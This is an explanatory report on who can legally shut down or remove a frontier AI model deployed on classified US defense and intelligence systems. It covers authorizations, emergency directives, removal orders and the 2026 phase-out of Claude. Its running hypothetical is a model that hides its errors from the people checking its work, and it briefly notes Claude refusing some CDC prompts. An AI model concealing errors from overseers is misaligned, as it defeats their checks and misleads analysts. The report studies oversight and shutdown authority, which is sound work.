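# Who can legally shut off an AI model running on classified government systems

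## What does it mean for an AI model to run on a classified system?

Since 2024, US defense and intelligence agencies have used commercial AI models to work with classified information. These are frontier models, the most capable that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train. The agencies run them on networks with no link to the public internet, and the company that trained a model usually cannot access those networks.

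Suppose such a company, the developer, delivers a model to the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) and keeps testing its own copy in the laboratory. In the sixth month, its researchers find that the model sometimes hides its errors from the people who check its work when it does long tasks with little supervision. By then the delivered copy is summarizing intelligence reports on a secret network. The researchers cannot see those summaries, so they do not know whether the fault has appeared there, but somebody still has to decide whether to shut the model off.

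The researchers would call the model misaligned because it behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its users intended. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department, lists as undisputed that language models can give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision. Not every unwelcome behavior is misalignment, though. In 2025 Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the general commercial version instead of one tailored to government work. The problem there seems to have been a product poorly suited to its customer rather than a model with aims of its own.

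"Who can shut it off?" is ambiguous because "can" may refer to legal or practical power. In an apartment building, for example, a city inspector has the authority to order an elevator out of service, and the owner must obey. The superintendent, who has the key to the machine room, has the ability to cut the power. The manufacturer has neither, but if it learns from an accident in another city that this type of brake fails, it may have a legal duty to warn the owner. A letter may fulfill that duty even if the elevator keeps running. The developer in the example above is in the manufacturer's position or a worse one, since it cannot even send someone to inspect the system.

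"Shutting off" a model can mean either shutdown or removal. Shutdown stops the model from answering requests, while removal also deletes it from the system so that nobody can simply restart it.

### From the training run to the analyst's screen

Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Anthropic trained separate versions of its models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. Commercial versions may refuse to work with classified material, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and the company trained Claude Gov to handle it. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* states that only people who work in classified environments can access these versions.

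The people who train the model work for the developer, and most of their work needs no clearance. For the work that does, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets defense contractors, granted Anthropic Top Secret facility and personnel clearances after 18 months of checks. A facility clearance makes a company eligible to receive classified information, and a personnel clearance does the same for one person. Neither clearance alone gives access to a particular system. A person also needs an account and a reason for access that the government accepts. Anthropic could therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and still, according to the court's findings, have no access to its own model once the Department was using it.

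Next, the developer hands over the weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, on the Department's systems, Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the Department or to a main defense contractor. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the cloud companies and the Department test it for security and behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback. After that, the model does not change. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. So in the example, the copy on the secret network has had its fault since the first day, and the tests before deployment did not catch it.

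The weights go to a cloud operator, the company that runs the classified data centers and the service through which other programs send prompts to the model. An integrator then connects that service to a mission system, the software that analysts and commanders work with. Both companies use their own employees. Under the government's industrial security rules, a company can sponsor an employee for a clearance, but only the government can grant one. For defense contractors, the same agency that vetted Anthropic usually makes that decision.

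The companies involved in one early deployment are publicly known. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform. The model ran through SageMaker, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for operating AI models, in a Palantir environment supported by AWS. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Department's networks, had accredited that environment for secret data. The announcement does not mention staff clearances. AWS and Palantir could each be called Claude's host, because AWS supplied the cloud and Palantir held the accredited environment on top of it. One company can also fill more than one role, as Google does by both training models and selling cloud services.

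Before an agency may use the system, a senior government official called the authorizing official must accept the risk in writing by signing an authorization to operate. The official may later revoke the authorization. Each authorization covers a set of components, called its boundary. The model may sit inside the mission system's boundary or in a cloud service with its own authorization. In the second case, different officials may have signed for the model and for the software around it.

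The last person in the chain is the analyst, who may be a civilian employee, a service member or a contractor with a clearance. The analyst types a question into the integrator's software, which gathers the relevant documents, sends them to the model with the question, and displays the answer. If the answer is wrong in the way the developer's researchers fear, the analyst is the person best placed to notice, but has probably never dealt with the developer.

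The chain varies by model. OpenAI's own account of its contract, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), describes an arrangement in which the company runs its own "safety stack", the classifiers and other checks around the model, and its engineers with clearances work alongside the government. The clauses it reprints deal with permitted uses, and none gives anyone the power to stop the model.

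### Secret data, impact levels and machines in the field

These systems carry three different labels, which press reports tend to confuse. The first, classification, applies to information. According to the German broadcaster DW, the government has three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The level depends on how much harm disclosure could do to national security, from "damage" for confidential to "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret.

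Impact levels are the Defense Department's scale for the data that a cloud service may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and Claude received authorization for both in June 2025. Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, so readers who learn that a model is approved for Level 7 still know little about which networks it will run on.

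The third label, "national security system," is a legal one. Under 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), it covers any information system that is used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organization on its behalf, and that meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that the system's use involves intelligence, cryptologic work, command and control of military forces, equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, or anything else critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission. Routine business such as payroll does not qualify under that last category. The second condition is that procedures for classified information protect the system at all times.

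The second condition is enough to decide most cases. A chatbot that only tidies up memos is part of a national security system if it does so on a secret network. This is true even if a company owns the data center, as long as the company operates the system for the agency. Under the first condition, a command and control system can qualify even if it holds nothing classified. National security systems follow different security rules from civilian systems, and one of the two statutes that the Department used to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk applies only to national security systems.

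None of the three labels specifies where the copies of a model physically are, which may matter more for a shutdown than any of the labels. A classified cloud region is a group of data centers cut off from the internet but connected to the government's own classified networks. Many analysts share one service there, and administrators can reach it from inside. A server on a ship or in a command post, by contrast, may hold its own copy of the weights and not be connected to any network. Both are air-gapped in the sense that neither connects to the internet or a less protected network, but the server is also cut off from the cloud region. A person therefore has to deliver any order to stop the model there, and removing the model means finding every such machine and deleting every copy.

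OpenAI's agreement avoids this difficulty by allowing deployment only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", which run the model at the place of use. OpenAI wanted this limit because it feared that edge devices could make autonomous weapons possible, but the limit also reduces the number of places where someone would have to turn the model off.

### Which models run on classified networks in late 2026

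In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put a model on the government's classified networks. He listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. In the lawsuit it filed in California in March 2026, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Department of War's classified systems.

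That changed within months. On February 27, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. On May 1 the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that had agreed to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list includes both developers and companies that mainly supply the cloud. Being listed did not mean that a company's models were already running. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still settling terms that day, and the department gave no dates for when the models would be available.

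Better evidence of actual use came from a September 10 briefing by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. All the work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and operations software, had moved months earlier, he said, and Maven's users were comparing newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT with Grok, the model from SpaceX's AI arm, xAI. The 90 percent is a rough figure, because Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and gave a round number without a count behind it. But his remarks do show that OpenAI's and xAI's models are in use on a classified system. The May announcement is weaker evidence for Google and the other companies.

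GenAI.mil, the general AI platform that the Department advertises, is much larger than its classified deployments and separate from them. The platform had 1.3 million users by May, and ChatGPT joined it on August 31. But Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT's approval was for unclassified work.

Claude's status on classified systems is less clear. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but on September 25 the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the Department's exclusion of Claude under a different statute. Yet in May the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. (OpenAI's agreement does not extend to that agency without a new contract.) Anthropic's *Claude for government* still listed Claude Gov for classified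 environments on AWS in mid-2026. Two weeks after the President's six-month period ended, Michael estimated that about a tenth of the Department's classified work had yet to move off Anthropic's models. He expected the rest to move by the end of September, but whether it did remains unconfirmed.

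## Can the authorizing official stop the model by revoking its authorization?

A Defense Department authorizing official can stop the model, within limits, by revoking an authorization to operate. The official may do this at any time and without a hearing, and the Department may not run a system without an authorization. But the authorization usually covers a whole system, not just the model, so the official may have to stop other parts of the system too. The same model may also keep running in systems that other officials authorized.

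### How a system gets its authorization

Three documents govern the process. The general one is *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's guidelines do not by themselves apply to national security systems, but the Defense Department adopted them for its own systems in Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* (October 2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive covers systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, which is closely held intelligence, and other systems that the agencies run mainly with intelligence funds.

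NIST divides the work into seven steps. The agency first prepares, which includes appointing officials and drawing the authorization boundary. It categorizes the system by how much harm would result if its information were leaked, corrupted or unavailable. Then it selects security controls, such as access rules and logging, and puts them in place. An assessor tests the controls and reports any weaknesses. In the sixth step, the authorizing official reads the security plan, the assessor's report and the plan for fixing those weaknesses, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The last step, monitoring, continues as long as the system runs.

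The official can make four kinds of decision:

- An authorization to operate lets the system run, usually until a set date and on stated conditions.
- A common control authorization covers safeguards that many systems share, such as a data center's physical security.
- An authorization to use lets an agency rely on a system that another agency has already authorized.
- A denial keeps the system from starting or, if it is already running, stops it.

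Directive 503 has a shorter list for intelligence agencies: authorized, authorized with conditions, or not authorized.

Only government personnel may be authorizing officials, so nobody at the developer, the cloud operator or the integrator can be one. In the Defense Department, the head of each component, such as a military service or defense agency, appoints them. They need training and relevant expertise, and they may not delegate the authorization decision. The commander of U.S. Strategic Command is the authorizing official for nuclear command, control and communications. In an intelligence agency, the authorizing official is normally the chief information officer, who decides on behalf of the agency's head. A delegated official may also authorize systems there, but only those where a breach would do low or moderate harm.

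The Department of Defense prefers to choose authorizing officials from the organizations that use the systems, so that they weigh the mission against security. As a result, the official who can stop the model will often work for the organization that relies on it.

### Grounds, speed and reversal

A Defense Department official may downgrade or revoke an authorization "at any time if risk conditions or concerns so warrant." Under this wording, a concern is enough, and the instruction doesn't require a finding that anyone broke a rule, notice to the companies involved, or a hearing. The official must, however, record the decision.

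NIST uses the word "rescission" and describes narrower grounds: a violation of policy, regulation, or the authorization's own conditions. A misaligned model might violate none of these. NIST also lets officials reach the same result by bringing forward the authorization's end date whenever their concern grows, or by ordering a new review and then denying authorization because the risk has become unacceptable.

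Directive 503 has no clause on revocation. The power to revoke presumably follows from the official's power to decide what risk the agency accepts, and from the agency head's authority behind that power. An intelligence official who withdraws an authorization would probably have to explain why in writing, since the directive requires a stated rationale for every authorization decision.

When an official denies authorization to a system already in operation, NIST's rule is that "all activity is halted." NIST treats rescission as a special case of denial, so the same should apply when an official revokes an authorization. None of the three texts sets a deadline in hours or provides a grace period. In the Defense Department, program managers must enforce the official's decisions, and the system loses its legal basis once the official revokes the authorization. Someone with administrator access,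 often an employee of the cloud operator or the integrator, then has to shut it down. An official who wants to give users time to move their work can instead set an end date a few weeks away.

Others in the Defense Department can interfere with the official's decision. Each of the Department's broad mission areas has a principal authorizing official, who resolves disputes within that area. Above these officials is the Department's Information Security Risk Management Committee. If the committee accepts a risk on behalf of the whole Department, "the receiving organization may not refuse to deploy the system." That clause concerns deployment, and it is unclear whether it would also prevent an official from revoking the authorization of a system already in use. Either way, officials must comply with certain directions from the committee.

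A component head who dislikes a revocation may also have the simpler option of replacing the authorizing official. Under NIST's guidelines, the new official reviews the existing file and can sign a new decision that accepts the risk. In the intelligence agencies, the head remains "ultimately responsible" for the official's decisions and could presumably reverse one. When an agency objects to a risk that another agency has accepted, the intelligence community's chief information officer mediates and, if that fails, makes recommendations to the head of the agency concerned.

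Pressure from superiors can lead an official to refuse an authorization, as well as to reverse a refusal. On February 28, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to authorize a Claude model. The refusal came the day after the President's order against Anthropic's products, so it is poor evidence of how the Commission judged the model's risks. It also may not have concerned a classified system. For classified systems at nuclear licensees and applicants, NRC's *Authorizing Official Program* names the director of the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response as the authorizing official and describes an on-site assessment followed by a written decision. It is unclear whether the February refusal went through that office. The Commission also refused an authorization rather than revoking one, so the case is not a precedent for stopping a model already in use.

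### What the Defense Department changed in 2025

In September 2025 the Defense Department announced a new framework for managing cybersecurity risk. It replaces the one officials had promised for months to "blow up," according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*.

The Department of Defense's own one-page chart of the *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* looks less drastic. It matches the construct's five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) to steps of the old process. "Authorize" falls under onboarding, and the authorization to operate appears among the ten principles at the top. Nearly a year later, *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still described the authorization to operate as the government's formal mechanism for approving software and cited Instruction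 8510.01 as a source for who does what. The power to revoke therefore seems to have survived.

The chart also includes a watch officer, who "makes decisions to disconnect" when monitoring of a running system finds a high risk. The officer works for the cybersecurity service provider, the organization that defends the system against attack. This could be much quicker than going to the authorizing official, who by Carroll's account may be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. The chart does not give the officer's criteria or indicate whether the authorizing official must agree.

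Disconnecting the system from the Department's network doesn't shut down the model either, and it may keep answering anyone who can reach it locally. Disconnection would have no effect on a shipboard server that already has no network connection. The watch officer would also need a reason to act, and a model that hides errors in its summaries would probably not set off a security alert.

### When the model is only a component

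Instruction 8510.01 requires an authorization to operate for whole systems, but not for components, software or external services, which go through a lighter procedure called "Assess Only." A model could therefore run on a secret network without its own authorization, and the official could revoke only the authorization for the system around it.

If the integrator has built the model into a mission system and the official revokes that system's authorization, analysts lose the system's maps, message feeds and databases as well as the model. The official can instead leave the authorization in force and add a condition that the model be removed. No clause in the instruction describes an order to remove one component, but several support such an order. Officials may "downgrade" an authorization as well as revoke it, and system owners must run their systems according to the official's directions.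 NIST also counts a breach of conditions as grounds for rescission, so an owner who ignored the order could lose authorization for the whole system.

Removing the model may disrupt users little if the integrator's software can switch to another developer's model. But if their work depends on that particular model, removing it may be nearly as disruptive as revoking the authorization and closing the system. The Defense Department's slow move away from Claude suggests that switching takes time.

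If the model runs in a cloud service that has its own authorization, the official of an agency that wants to use it does not have to repeat the whole process. The official can read the existing file, ask for extra safeguards and issue an authorization to use, accepting the risk for that agency's information only. This authorization needs no end date and lasts as long as the agency accepts the risk and the service's own authorization remains adequate.

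An official who withdraws an authorization to use ends only their own agency's use of the model. But an authorization to use depends on a valid authorization to operate from another federal body. If the official who authorized the cloud service to operate revokes that approval, every agency that relied on it loses the basis for its authorization to use.

Agencies that relied on a shared authorization may not learn of a fault that one of them finds. NIST expects the organization that authorized a shared service to tell its customers about significant changes and about events that compromise their information. But its provisions on authorization to use don't require a customer to report a fault that led it to stop using the service.

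A popular model will usually fall under many authorizations. Carroll explains that the process evaluates people and procedures along with the technology, so the same software needs a separate authorization when a different unit uses it for a different mission. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials. A military system that takes in sensitive compartmented information needs an intelligence authorization as well as a military one. Under Directive 503, officials also evaluate systems separately at each classification level, so a model on both a secret and a top secret network needs two decisions.

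Some of these systems are built on a shared platform. Carroll lists Palantir's Foundry among the platforms that the government has already assessed and that other programs build on. Such a platform can satisfy more than 80 percent of the controls required for software designed to run on it. If an official revoked the platform's authorization, the programs built on it would lose most of the controls that their own authorizations depend on.

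Carroll proposes that, for defined classes of system, a valid authorization from any defense or intelligence official should allow a system to be fielded immediately across a service. She would exclude nuclear command and control, among others. This would get useful software to troops sooner, but it might also spread a flawed model to many more places before anyone found the flaw. Such a rule would need a matching rule for revocations, so that withdrawing the first approval reached everyone who had relied on it.

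### An invented example with twelve systems

In an invented case, a cloud region for secret data hosts one copy of a model, and twelve mission systems send it questions. Five officials authorized the region and the systems. The official at a defense network agency authorized the cloud region, including the model, and two of the mission systems. An Army official authorized four, an Air Force official three, a Navy official two and an intelligence agency's official one.

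| Decision | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The network agency's official revokes the cloud authorization | The model for all twelve systems, and everything else in the cloud region | Any parts of the twelve systems hosted elsewhere |
| The network agency's official revokes the authorizations of the agency's two mission systems | Those two systems | The model and ten systems |
| The Army official revokes four authorizations | Four systems | The model and eight systems |
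| The Air Force official revokes three | Three systems | The model and nine systems |
| The Navy official revokes two | Two systems | The model and ten systems |
| The intelligence agency's official revokes one | One system | The model and eleven systems |

If the Army official is the first to hear that the model is misaligned and revokes all four authorizations, soldiers lose four systems, including the parts unrelated to the model, while eight other systems keep getting answers from the same weights. If the Air Force, Navy and intelligence officials do the same, ten systems are down, but the network agency's two are still using the model. Even if all twelve mission systems stopped, the weights would remain in the cloud region, where another system could connect to them.

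Only the network agency's official can stop the model on all twelve systems at once. Revoking the cloud authorization would do this, but it would also shut down everything else in the region, which might include systems that have never used the model. It would be better to keep the authorization and add a condition requiring the cloud operator to take the model out of service. The twelve systems would then lose only the model. The same condition could also require the operator to delete the weights, so that the model is removed as well as shut down.

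The other four officials cannot give that order. Each can tell the owners of their own systems to stop calling the model, which is less disruptive than revoking whole authorizations and has the same effect on the model. Otherwise, they can only ask the network agency's official to act or take the dispute to a higher body. Carroll found no consolidated directory of authorizing officials and their responsibilities. She describes the trouble this causes for program managers who need a signature, but it would also make it harder to warn all five officials about a fault.

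If one of the Navy's systems also ran on thirty ships, each with its own copy of the weights, nothing the network agency's official did to the cloud region would affect those copies. The Navy official might be able to revoke authorization for all thirty in one decision, because NIST allows a "type authorization" for identical copies of a system at many sites. Revoking it would end the legal basis for running every copy, but someone would still have to get the order to each ship.

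### Does misalignment count as a security risk?

The model in the earlier example hides its errors from the people who check its work, but nobody has broken into the network, and the weights are the same file the official approved. The glossary of Instruction 8510.01 defines cybersecurity risk as the probability of exposure, loss or reputational harm from a cyberattack or breach. The model's behavior does not meet that definition, so an official might conclude that someone else is responsible for dealing with it.

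But the power to revoke does not depend on that definition. The revocation clause refers more loosely to "risk conditions or concerns," and the official's basic task is to judge whether the risk to operations, individuals and the nation is acceptable. The same glossary has a broader term, "cyber risk," which covers threats from any event in information technology. The process also counts corrupted information as a harm from the start, and an intelligence summary with a concealed error arguably qualifies. Directive 503 gives intelligence officials even more room because they must weigh mission needs, counterintelligence, civil liberties and other policy requirements along with security. An official would therefore have a sound basis for revoking an authorization because of misalignment.

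It is much more doubtful that the process would bring the problem to the official's attention. Assessors check security controls, and the model could pass every check. Carroll argues that the expertise needed to assess a model's training data and decision boundaries "bears no resemblance" to the skills needed to complete an authorization file. In her hypothetical case, an assessor who does not know AI systems spends one to two weeks on the software for a drone swarm and wants some documents that are impossible to produce for a model. Carroll relied on public documents and practitioners' accounts because she found no baseline data on the process, so her study is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are.

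Her remedy is to have automated AI "red teams" attack each system continuously while it is in use, instead of treating most of the controls as a checklist. She has hostile intruders in mind, but the same method might catch some kinds of misalignment if the testers were also told to look for misleading answers.

The intelligence agencies have rules written for AI. Under Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each agency has a chief AI officer who oversees AI systems, including their removal from use. The officer also has a say in authorizing systems that contain AI when needed to ensure compliance. Agencies must have a process for responding to unexpected or inaccurate outputs and must test for unexpected shifts in performance. These rules come much closer to addressing misalignment than security controls do, but a test for shifts could still miss a fault that the model has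 had since it arrived, because its performance would not have changed.

Directive 505 may also slow a planned removal. If removing a model could seriously disrupt another agency's work, the agency removing it must give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change. If the change is unexpected, it need only give notice "as soon as practicable," and that rule would presumably cover an emergency shutdown.

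### Does a new version need a new authorization?

Because developers cannot patch a delivered model, the usual fix for misalignment is a new model. The official has to approve the new model only if it counts as a significant change, which NIST defines as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. NIST lists an upgraded application as an example, but only if the upgrade is likely to have that effect, and each agency sets its own criteria. The Defense Department's instruction also requires action for significant modifications, but it refers readers to an online guide for what qualifies, and only people with Department credentials or sponsorship can open that guide.

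When an agency replaces a model, it could defend either seeking a new authorization decision or treating the swap as routine maintenance. The servers, user accounts and access rules may all stay the same, but the new model may have faults that the old one lacked. The usual tests before deployment might catch such faults, though the agency can run them without a new decision by the authorizing official.

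Carroll notes that "significant" has no precise definition in practice. Program managers can install an update and defend their reading of the word later, or they can wait months for the official's review. If they wait to replace a misaligned model, the flawed version can keep running under its existing authorization. An official who insists on a full review of the replacement should therefore also decide whether the old model may keep running during that review.

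A new use, like a new version, can lead to a new authorization decision. NIST lists the addition of a core mission among the changes that may call for one, so moving an unchanged model from summarizing reports to planning operations could qualify. Without such a change, the official may not review the system again until its authorization expires, which Carroll puts at one to three years after it is signed.

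## Which officials can order the model removed from many systems at once?

A department's head or chief information officer can order a model removed from systems across the department. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can issue emergency orders for classified systems across the government, but only to deal with a threat to information security. The President can order every agency to stop using a model, with or without such a threat. Authorizing officials, who rank lower, can stop a model only on the systems they have authorized.

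### Agency heads and chief information officers

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes agency heads responsible for the security of their agencies' computer systems, including those that contractors run on an agency's behalf (44 U.S.C. § 3554). The agency head delegates authority to the chief information officer to ensure compliance, and other senior officials must carry out their security duties as that officer directs. Section 3557 gives the head of any agency that operates or controls a national security system the same responsibility for that system.

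Neither section expressly lets a chief information officer order a product off every system in the agency, but the officer probably couldn't direct everyone else's security work without that power. In the earlier example of twelve systems, four of the five authorizing officials work for the Defense Department. The Department's chief information officer could give all four the same instruction on the same day, without their having to find one another first. If the fifth worked for the CIA, which is outside the Department, that official could ignore the instruction.

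Under FISMA, the White House budget office normally oversees agencies' information security, but the Defense Secretary sets policy for the most sensitive military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the most sensitive intelligence systems. The Director can therefore require intelligence agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the risk, but that authority probably doesn't include switching off one agency's model.

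### Cyber Command's orders to military networks

Military commanders may be able to act more quickly on the Defense Department's own networks. In 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel created Directive Authority for Cyberspace Operations, a standing power to issue binding orders to every part of the Department's information network, according to DVIDS, the Department's media service. The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), part of U.S. Cyber Command, holds this authority.

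A commander with this authority could presumably order every unit to block its connection to a model, without waiting for any authorizing official. The order would have to concern the security, operation or defense of the network, and it would not override a combatant commander's control of their own forces. If a commander wanted to keep the model during an operation, the Defense Secretary might have to settle the dispute. Blocking connections would shut the model down but leave its weights on the servers.

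### Why the civilian cybersecurity agency has no say

On ordinary civilian networks, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order a dangerous product offline. When there is a substantial threat to an agency's information security, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency directive telling the agency to take "any lawful action" with a system. In practice, CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues these directives.

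The Secretary of Homeland Security's emergency directives do not apply to classified systems. Section 3553 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code excludes national security systems from both the Secretary's general role in information security and the emergency power. It also excludes other military and intelligence systems if a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission. Section 3554 requires every agency head to obey emergency directives, but this duty cannot extend to systems for which the Secretary has no power to issue them.

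Some civilian departments have both ordinary and secret networks. If the State Department ran the same model on both, CISA could have it removed from the ordinary network by that evening but would have no power to remove it from the secret one.

### The NSA director and the Committee on National Security Systems

For classified systems, the NSA director has a similar emergency power as "National Manager" for national security systems. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 strengthened that role in January 2022 by letting the director issue binding directives to other agencies, as the NSA announced at the time. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 12, rescinded both that memorandum and a 1990 directive on the same subject.

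The new memorandum keeps the director's emergency directives but moves most other binding orders to the Committee on National Security Systems. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Its other members are the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the federal government, and the NSA's deputy national manager. The committee had 90 days to decide which of the director's older standing directives to keep.

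Both the director and the committee can tell an agency to take "any lawful action" in operating a classified system, which seems to include shutting down a model. The director's power expressly covers systems that contractors run for an agency. The director can act only on a substantial threat to information security or on intelligence that an adversary is able and intends to attack. The committee can act on a lesser threat if it is known or reasonably suspected. Neither has to wait for an incident, so a laboratory finding could be enough if it revealed a threat that met the relevant standard.

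Whether misalignment counts as a threat to information security is debatable. FISMA defines information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. A model that leaks documents or uses an account without permission is clearly such a threat. If a model only hides its own errors, the NSA director could argue, as an authorizing official could, that a concealed error corrupts the information. FISMA's definition does include guarding against "improper information modification." An agency that wanted to keep the model could answer that nobody had altered any records and that the model had simply performed poorly.

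If the agency were reluctant to comply, it could also cite the last section of the memorandum, which bars any measure that would "impede the conduct or support of" military or intelligence activities. Read literally, this could block the removal of any tool that analysts rely on, but that reading is probably too broad, since almost any emergency directive slows somebody's work. Under a 2022 law, the heads of intelligence agencies may also exempt a system from the director's ordinary minimum security requirements if they follow the director's procedures. Congress receives a yearly report on these exemptions.

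Agencies may also not know which of their systems use the model. The memorandum requires each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year. The inventory must at least count the systems, but it does not have to record which models each one uses. An agency ordered to remove the model could have to start by asking every system owner whether their system uses it.

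### Removal orders under the supply chain law

A 2018 law created a formal procedure for taking a product out of government systems. Section 1323 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41* starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. The council recommends a removal order, explains why less intrusive measures would not do, and notifies the company, which has 30 days to object. One of three officials then decides:

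- The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies' ordinary systems.
- The Defense Secretary decides for the Defense Department and for national security systems in general.
- The Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies and for systems with sensitive compartmented information, except where the Defense Secretary's power already covers them.

Agencies must comply, although the council's procedures allow exceptions. The Defense Secretary may delegate removal orders to the head of Cyber Command. Unlike FISMA, this procedure also lets the Defense Secretary order a product removed from another department's classified systems, such as the State Department's secret network.

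But this process is slow and rarely used. The first public order came in September 2025, seven years after Congress passed the law, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence excluded the products of Acronis, a Swiss software company, and ordered their removal from intelligence systems. Contractors with the relevant contract clause have to check for new orders only once every three months, so some could learn of an order up to three months after it is issued.

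The procedure is also a poor fit for accidental misalignment because it deals with supply chain risk. In its lawsuit over a different section of the same law, Anthropic argued that Congress wrote that section to stop intentional sabotage. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department's exclusion of the company, so the law may reach further than Anthropic argued. A developer that had reported the fault itself could save time by replying to the council immediately instead of using its 30 days.

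### The President

The President can give orders to all of these officials. No statute has to list this power, because the agency heads work for the President, and the Defense Secretary is also under the President's military command.

The President must still obey other laws. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that President Trump's order against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, but it rejected a claim that the order violated the separation of powers. An order based on test results showing that a model is misaligned would be much easier to defend, since it wouldn't punish anyone for speaking.

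President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, also sets a general policy on who should control these models. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires the systems to be "controllable," meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not name the official who should take that action. The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and that policy would be a sensible place to name one. Some of the answer may also be in a classified annex that the President ordered at the same time.

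The table applies these powers to an expanded version of the earlier example. One copy of the model still runs in the Defense Department's secret cloud region, and the CIA now has its own copy on a top secret network for sensitive compartmented information.

| Who gives the order | Defense Department's copy | CIA's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Secretary or the Department's chief information officer | Yes | No |
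| CIA director or the CIA's chief information officer | No | Yes |
| Cyber Command, through a network order | Yes | No |
| NSA director, through an emergency directive | Yes, for a substantial information security threat | Yes, on the same condition |
| Defense Secretary, through a supply chain removal order | Yes, after the council's recommendation | No |
| Director of National Intelligence, through a supply chain removal order | No | Yes, after the council's recommendation |
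| Secretary of Homeland Security, through an emergency directive | No | No |
| President | Yes | Yes |

### How the Defense Department removed Claude

In the only public case of officials ordering a frontier model off classified systems, they acted because of a contract dispute, not because anyone had found the model to be misaligned.

The President issued his order in a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026, and gave the Department a six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that Anthropic would continue to serve the Department for no more than six months, which made August 27 the latest end date.

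The detailed instructions came from Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer. The court dates her memorandum to March 5, while Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) gives March 6. Davies told every part of the Department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. These included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products in their work for the Department. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative." Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

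On March 26 the California court temporarily blocked the President's and Hegseth's orders. It left the Department free to move to other AI providers by lawful means, which Anthropic has never disputed it could do. A week later, Davies signed a second memorandum, which Breaking Defense (2026) obtained. It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." She probably wanted the removal to continue without depending on a designation that the court had blocked. The new memorandum also restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline from September 2 to September 29.

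Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10, 195 days after the President's post. There is no public confirmation that the rest moved by the deadline, and no public count of the exemptions.

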